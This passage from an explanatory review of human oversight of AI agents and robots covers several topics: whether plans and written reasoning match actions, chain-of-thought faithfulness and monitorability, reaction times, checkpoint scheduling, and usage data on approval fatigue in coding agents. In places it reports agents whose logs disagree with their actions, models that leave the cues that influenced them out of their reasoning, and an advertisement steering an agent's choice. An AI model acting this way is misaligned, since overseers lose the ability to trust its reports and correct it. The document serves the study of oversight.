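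On average, the hand was already within about 0.4 centimetres of its stated position before this training, and within 0.2 centimetres afterwards. The robot would have seemed very faithful to its plan if judged by position alone, but a gripper that opens when it should stay closed will drop the cup. Even with a 91.8% match, the gripper setting is wrong in about one movement in 12. If these errors were independent, the gripper would match its stated setting throughout ten movements only 43% of the time.

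Better agreement also made correcting the robot's steps more useful. When GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rewrote incorrect steps, success at inserting a flower rose from 24% to 52% without the extra training, and from 26% to 66% with it. Because the corrections came from another model, this doesn't show that people would have spotted the same errors. People would also want to read something like "pick up the soup" rather than a list of distances and angles, and Zhang and colleagues leave matching such higher-level plans to future work.

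Driving software also doesn't always do what it announces. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tested planners that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then produce a path for the car. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the path matched the named manoeuvre in 52–83% of cases, depending on how the planner was trained.

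They also checked whether the description fitted the scene, the justification followed from the description, the manoeuvre followed from the justification, and the path fitted the justification. Only 25–61% of cases passed every check. They had trained the best version to be consistent, and its paths were only slightly less accurate than those of a version trained for accuracy alone.

The judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. In a trial on 100 cases, it agreed with the majority of four human judges 87–95% of the time, depending on the check. That agreement is high enough to show large differences between planners, but some apparent mismatches are probably the judge's errors.

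Foutter and colleagues also used an image model to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. In one scene, a planner wrote that the car needed to slow down for a cyclist, then produced a path on which the car sped up. Reading the text would have reassured a passenger just when they needed to intervene.

The planner trained for consistency recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in only 7.6% of cases. The paper describes this as 1.6 times the rate of a leading driving model, but the percentages imply about five scenes compared with three. None of the planners had trained on artificial images, and this test was stricter than the checks on ordinary scenes, so the results don't show how much fidelity falls in an emergency. But they suggest designers shouldn't assume that fidelity measured on ordinary roads will hold in an emergency.

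### Whether the plan controls the action

An agent may do what its plan describes even if the plan didn't influence the action. If a robot has already chosen to pick up the soup based on the camera image, it will do so whatever plan it writes. To find out whether the plan affects the action, researchers have to change the plan's text and see whether the action changes too.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated robot arm that writes out its reasoning before each short burst of movement. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the written reasoning, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran each combination 600 times over ten tasks, all in a scene where the robot could learn what to do only from language.

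| Instruction | Written reasoning | Completed the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written by the robot from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points and helped in all ten tasks, so the text did influence the movement. The researchers had expected a stronger influence, predicting success within 5–15 points of the fully correct condition, but it fell 38 points short of that condition. The robot seems to have used both the instruction and its written reasoning when they disagreed.

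The second row matters most to a supervisor watching the text for errors. The robot completed the intended task three times in four even though its written reasoning named the wrong objects, so a supervisor who stopped it every time would mostly have interrupted a robot that was about to succeed. This result may exaggerate the problem, because many of the substituted names referred to objects that weren't in the scene, so the robot couldn't have acted on them. A robot's own errors might also affect its movements more than errors that researchers insert.

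The text mattered less in scenes with less ambiguity for it to resolve. In earlier runs on three other sets of tasks, the same change to the reasoning lowered the success rate by only 3–6 points.

According to a summary of this work in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the robot's movements depended on the object names in the text but hardly at all on the order of the steps or on words for positions. A person reading "take the soup on the left, then the butter" could therefore trust "soup" more than "left" or "then", at least with this controller.

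People can sometimes correct a robot through its written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues describe an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which a robot's reasoning was rewritten once per attempt, using human feedback. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

Written plans can also strongly affect software agents. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in what to look up first. One plan might tell a travel agent to check hotel ratings before prices, and the other the reverse. Agents also did each task without a plan. The main experiment tested two models on 160 customer-service and office tasks.

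In one set of retail tasks, the agent looked up the first item, A, in 91% of runs when the plan put A first, 85% when it had no plan, and only 0.3% when the plan put the other item first. Comparing only the first two figures would understate the plan's effect, because the agent usually chose A even without a plan. Across both models and all kinds of task, switching which item the plan put first changed how often the agent chose A by 67–99 percentage points, while adding a plan that put A first changed it by only 6–24.

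An agent repeatedly doing what it announced is weak evidence that its plan controls its actions. An agent that announces it will check ratings first, and then does so, might have done the same without the plan. A user can learn more by editing the plan and seeing whether the agent follows the new version.

The agents' default choices depended partly on the order in which records were listed. In a second experiment with three models, Li and colleagues reversed a customer's list of orders or reservations. Without a plan, the share of runs in which the agent started with the record that was originally first fell by 63–98 percentage points. With a plan, the agents followed the stated priority almost every time, whichever way the list was ordered.

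These results concern the first thing an agent looked up. This control did not clearly make the agents more successful. Over complete tasks, success with a plan ranged from 19 points lower to 8 points higher than without one, with no clear difference in the customer-service tasks. The researchers supplied the plans, and an agent might follow its own plan more closely or less closely than a supplied one.

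Longer tasks give agents more chances to depart from their plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent using four models and eight variations of a plan. Periodically reminding the agent of the plan reduced violations and helped it solve more problems, but a poor plan made it perform worse than having no plan. This is a reason to repeat an approved plan to an agent as it works, provided the plan is good.

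### Reasons that leave something out

Even when an agent carries out its plan exactly, its explanation may leave out the real reason for the plan. Researchers often test language models for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

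*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mention cues planted to influence their answers. They did so more often than seven non-reasoning models, which rarely mentioned the cues. The rate varied widely with the type of cue, so a model that mentions following a professor's opinion may not mention copying a pattern in the examples it has seen.

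What people learn also depends on which text they see. A model might mention a hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, so a user who saw only the answer would not learn about the hint. Many products show users only a short answer or summary, so a good result for the full reasoning may be weak evidence about the text people read.

Models can also appear faithful but still be hard to monitor, because they leave key factors out of their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research that found this, and also found that some model families were much easier to monitor than others.

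*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too strict, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, since a hint might lead a model to a real argument for B, which the model then accurately gives as its reasoning. The paper also warns that a model may mention a hint that didn't affect its reasoning, so checking for mentions of the hint can mislead in both directions. The paper tested fairly small models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters.

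The objection is reasonable if the question is whether the written steps led to the answer, but a supervisor may also need to know what prompted those steps. If an agent recommends a hotel because of its location, and considered the location only because of an instruction in the hotel's advertisement, the user would want to know about the advertisement. Comparing the announced hotel with the booked one would not reveal this. A developer could test for such influences by removing the advertisement, or reversing the list of hotels, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

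Users have little published information for judging particular models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI reported some, but they measured and reported faithfulness in different ways. Google DeepMind had studied faithfulness in separate research but did not report such tests systematically in its main safety reports. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

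### Reading the plan inside the model

Written plans can be incomplete or wrong, so another approach is to look for the plan inside the network that chooses the actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned by trial and error, and nobody had programmed it to plan.

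The researchers first used probes, simple models trained to predict one fact from a network's internal activity. A probe might predict which way the player will push a box several moves later. They then examined how these plans formed inside the network. Finally, they altered the plans and found that the network's behaviour changed.

The last step matters because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. If changing the decoded plan also changes the moves, the plan must help produce them. Written reasoning needs the same kind of test, so Trinh and colleagues swapped the object names.

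If a program drew the planned pushes on the Sokoban board, someone watching might see that a box was about to go into a corner and stop the game in time. The program would get the plan from the network that chooses the moves, so it could show a plan even though the network never wrote one. But Bush and colleagues studied the network, not human observers, so their work doesn't show that people would catch more bad moves.

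Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in a language model that was writing rhyming verse. Before starting a line, the model represented a possible word to end it, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model wrote a line ending in a different word. This is good evidence that a language model can plan ahead, but knowing the planned ending of a line does little to help someone supervising an agent that is about to make a payment.

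Decoding is also much easier when researchers know what to look for. Sokoban has a small board and only a few kinds of move. But a web agent might be about to send an email, accept a contract or choose a more expensive ticket, and researchers would have to train a probe for each plan that worried them. Most supervisors would need such a tool to read a network's activity, so the decoded plan would be another display that could be wrong. Its developers would need to measure how often it was right about harmful actions in particular, as they would for a written plan.

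## Can a foreseen error be corrected in time?

Suppose the display accurately shows that the arm is reaching for the full cup, and the person at the table understands this and knows it is wrong. They still have to decide to interfere and do so before the robot's fingers close. Whether they succeed depends on how much time is left and how much they need to know to correct the robot.

### How much warning is enough

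Suppose a robot's hand is 60 centimetres from a cup and moves at 30 centimetres per second, so the reach takes 2 seconds. If the hand moves in a straight line, the person works out the target after 1.5 seconds. They then need 0.3 seconds to see that the cup is full, 0.2 to decide that it matters and 0.3 to hit a stop button, and the arm takes another 0.1 to halt. This takes 0.9 seconds in total, but the hand reaches the cup in 0.5.

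Now suppose legible motion lets them work out the target 33% sooner, the gain Dragan and colleagues measured with the coloured cups. They then have 1 second left, and the arm stops 3 centimetres short of the cup.

These times are invented, and they are optimistic for somebody who isn't expecting a mistake, but they show that a modest gain in anticipation can decide the outcome only when the margin is small. If the arm moved twice as fast, the whole reach would take 1 second, and the person would be too late with either kind of motion. If a spot of light appeared on the cup 1 second before this faster arm moved, they would have 2 seconds in all. If they took 0.4 seconds to notice the light, they would need 1.3 seconds, so they would have time to spare. If they were looking at their phone for the first second, they would again be too late.

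The machine's own stopping time matters much more for a vehicle. A car travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 2 seconds and 14 metres to stop, however quickly somebody presses the button.

Designers can give people more time to correct a machine by making it pause before it acts, but the pause delays every action, not just the wrong ones. If a robot arm pauses for a second before each reach and one reach in 200 is wrong, people wait more than three minutes for each error they might prevent. That delay is easy to justify if an error could spill a cup onto a laptop, but harder if the worst outcome is a cold coffee.

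Software agents often leave more time. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, the web agent took about 13 seconds per step on the assigned tasks, which is plenty of time for someone who is watching. But people use agents partly so that they don't have to watch. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised real agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and editing images. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control.

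### Stopping, pushing and rewriting

Stopping the machine is the correction that requires the least understanding. A person only has to know that something is wrong, not what the robot should do instead. But stopping leaves the job unfinished and isn't always safe. A car that stops in the middle of a junction may cause a worse accident than the one its passenger wanted to avoid.

To edit a plan, people need to know what should happen instead and how the agent turns a step into actions, as the currency task in the experiment by He and colleagues showed. Editing also takes far longer than pressing a button, so it is useful only before the agent starts or while it waits.

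With some robot arms, people can push the arm where they want it. This is quick and needs no knowledge of the robot's software. But if the robot treats the push as a disturbance, it returns to its old path as soon as the person lets go, and they have to push it again next time. Researchers have therefore designed robots that learn from the push.

Imagine a robot that carries cups across a table and chooses its path by weighing several things, including how far the cup stays from a laptop. Its planned path passes 10 centimetres from the laptop, and somebody pushes the arm so that it passes at 30. One common method compares the two paths and changes the weight the robot gives to each feature in proportion to the difference:

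new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature on the pushed path − feature on the planned path)

Here the difference is 20 centimetres, so the robot gives more weight to distance from the laptop and will keep further away on later trips too. But people can't push an arm in a way that changes only one thing. If the same push also lowered the hand by 5 centimetres, the robot would also learn to carry cups lower, which nobody intended.

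The person can't tell from the push which lesson the robot has drawn, and might not find out until the next trip, when the cup knocks over a vase. A display of what the robot has learned, such as the path it would now take or a line reading "keep cups low and away from the laptop", would let them object before that happens. It could also stop them from repeating a lesson the robot has already learned. Unlike the other planned-action displays described so far, it shows how a correction will affect many future actions. The same doubts still apply, because the person has to recognise that "keep cups low" is a bad rule, and it may seem sensible when there is no vase on the table.

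Editing a robot's written steps is the most precise way to correct it, but it works only if the words control the movement. The robot that Trinh and colleagues studied hardly responded to words for position. With a robot like that, changing "soup" to "butter" might well help, but changing "the left cup" to "the right cup" might do nothing. The person would find out only by watching the arm, when it may be too late to try again.

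### How often to check a long task

In a long software task, the agent can wait as long as the user likes, so the question is when it should wait. If an agent gets each step wrong 2% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A user who checks only at the end may find that the agent went wrong at step 3 and based all its later work on the mistake. Approving all 20 steps would catch the error at once, but the user might have done the job faster alone. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants would rather have done a task themselves than checked the agent's every step.

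Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Participants mostly dealt with errors in a sequence that Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They looked at the final screen to see whether it was right. If it wasn't, they checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They told the agent how to fix it, then waited while the agent redid everything from there.

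The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actions. In one case, the log recorded a click on July 4th as the start of a hotel booking, but the screenshot showed July 9th. People had to compare the two to find the error. They missed an error in five of the 40 runs. Three of these runs involved a cooking game in which the agent kept acting after its first mistake, and people overlooked the mistake because they expected the agent to correct it later.

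Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next ask at step j. The expected time from i to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = confirm j + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose i+1 to m + correct m + redo m to j + V(m − 1)]

V(j) is the shortest expected time from a confirmed step j to the end, and the sum covers every step m where the first error could have occurred. A program works backwards from the last step, finding the best next checkpoint for each position.

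This example uses invented times to show the trade-off for the agent with 20 steps and a 2% error rate. Each check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a past step takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 10 seconds. The repair times below include a fresh check after each repair. They leave out the time spent telling the agent what to fix, which hardly depends on the schedule, and the small chance of another mistake in the redone steps.

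| When the user checks | Checking | Expected repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 60 seconds |
| After steps 10 and 20 | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 50 seconds |
| After every fifth step | 40 seconds | 19 seconds | 59 seconds |
| After every step | 200 seconds | 9 seconds | 209 seconds |

Two checks are best here, but one or four cost only about 10 seconds more. Checking every step is by far the worst.

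To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played the cooking game. They set the agent's accuracy between 87.5% and 93% per step, so it would have completed only about a third of the tasks without an error. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks at the moments the model chose and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted an error in each of these runs and added one run without any.

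With the model's checks, the average time fell by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229 (p < 0.001). People saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but they took 4.5% longer when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker because there were fewer new steps to think about. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred to check at the end.

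This is good evidence that a few well-spaced checks save time with an agent that often goes wrong. It is weaker evidence for the model's choice of when to check, because the only alternative people tried was a single check at the end. In the researchers' simulations, randomly placed checks did only slightly worse than the model's, as long as there were about the right number.

The study also does not show that people catch more errors this way. Six in seven runs contained an error, so participants had every reason to look hard. The model assumes that a user who checks a step always judges it correctly, and that everything before a confirmed step is right. Both assumptions are doubtful, given how many errors people missed in the studies of software agents described earlier. If someone confirms step 10 without noticing that the agent chose the wrong dates at step 4, the model will never send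 them back to step 4, which makes the failed early check worse than no check.

The schedule of checks also depends on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated 16-step task, the model scheduled a check at nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps or fewer right, and only at the end when it got 99% right. Even at 99%, about one task in seven would contain an error. Waiting until the end is sensible if an error only means redoing some work, but if step 9 is a payment, the user may not get the money back. The model accounts only for time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should include other kinds of loss and make checks compulsory before high-stakes actions.

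Programmers also seem to want agents to check in at some points, rather than at every step or not at all. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### What users of coding agents do

Records from a widely used agent show how people divide their attention when nobody is running an experiment on them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in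 around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.)

One interpretation is that people stop checking the agent as they get used to it, which would fit research on complacency. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for signs of trouble, stepping in when it matters.

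The rise in interruptions supports the second reading less than it first appears to. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn approval off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent during a turn. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were stopping fewer errors overall. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more input.

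Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others people had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% applied to new and experienced users alike, interruptions to supply context or corrections would rise from about 1.6 turns in 100 for new users to 2.9 for experienced ones, which is a small increase compared with the number of actions that now run without anyone approving them.

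### What approval is worth

The case for turning approval off depends on how useful it was. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

Neither figure measures how well people judged. If 97% of the requests were harmless and people refused the rest, a 97% approval rate would reflect perfect judgment. Someone may also reject a sound plan because it has given them a better idea. But the sharp contrast suggests that people are more willing to argue with a plan than with a permission request, which they treat as something to get past. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and it relates to what they wanted, whereas a permission request may be the fortieth that afternoon and concern a command they only half understand.

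Anthropic also commissioned a direct test. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task with the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, but the testers didn't know that. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

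These people saw the exact action before it happened, had all the time they needed, and could prevent it by pressing a key. They must have failed either to recognise the danger or to decide to act on it, and the decline over the session suggests that many had stopped reading.

The test was limited because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most requests in its product with an automatic check by default. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). In a blog post on the announcement, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that constant requests wear people down. But he pointed out that the check still let 11% of the commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's wider claims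 about security.

Keeping human review as a backup to the automatic check would have helped very little in this test, because people had refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. People might do better if they saw only the doubtful cases, since they would have far fewer requests to read, but the test didn't cover that.

### Correction after the fact

Independent data suggest that users of coding agents do most of their correcting after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers agreed to share. People interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In about 46%, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The researchers used a language model to classify these responses, so the exact share is uncertain, but a few misread messages could not explain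 a tenfold gap.

Correcting errors after the agent has acted makes sense for code, which people can usually test and undo, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that sends emails. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, so late correction is good enough for most work. Advance warning is most useful for the few actions that can't be undone.

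The sessions also offer some evidence on whether people check the agent's work less or just choose better what to check. In 41% of them, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the programmer kept. People objected about as often in these sessions as in the others, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. But according to an automatic scanner, this code introduced nearly four times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves (0.47 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.12). The projects may have differed in other ways, and not all of the scanner's warnings are real faults. Still, the most likely explanation is that people object to faults they can see, such as a button that does nothing, and miss security holes because nothing visibly goes wrong.

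Both readings of Anthropic's data may therefore be partly right. Experienced users seem to shift their attention from individual actions to plans and results. They will catch an error that shows up in a plan or a result, but miss one that appears only in a command they no longer read.

### Longer tasks and more agents

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Most turns are still short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But as tasks grow, approving each action becomes less useful, because there are more requests and people read them less carefully. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and it regards both figures as upper bounds.

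Correcting errors in time is harder when several agents run at once. Suppose each agent asks for approval every two minutes, and the user needs 15 seconds to answer properly. Four agents take up half of the user's time and eight take up all of it. Beyond that, either the agents wait or the user stops reading the requests. Watching for errors becomes impractical with even fewer agents, since a person can follow only one screen at a time. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, the agent handed at least one task to another agent, so a user who had started a single job might already have several agents to supervise, and a stop button would have to stop all of them.

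Reviewing the result works better, but it has a limit too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 since adopting agents. At 200 lines an hour, reading 10,000 lines would take 50 hours. The paper also cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people finish a first task, but those people understood the code less well and lost most of their advantage when they had to extend it without the agent. People who haven't followed the work may see that a result is wrong and still not know how to correct it.

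Approving a plan takes the same time whether the agent then runs for three minutes or three hours. But in a longer task, the agent makes more choices after approval, so the plan determines less of the outcome. Checkpoints at milestones can partly make up for this if the agent presents the choices it has made since the last checkpoint, not just the steps it has completed.

An agent can also ask when it is unsure, which takes no effort from the user while things go well. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among the programmers Baumann and colleagues studied, however, the agent asked in about 3% of turns and people interrupted slightly more often. Either way, this works only if the agent recognises its own doubt. An agent that can't find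 the price of a youth ticket might stop and ask, but if it treats its own estimate as good enough, it will carry on, and the user won't be able to tell that the total includes an estimate.
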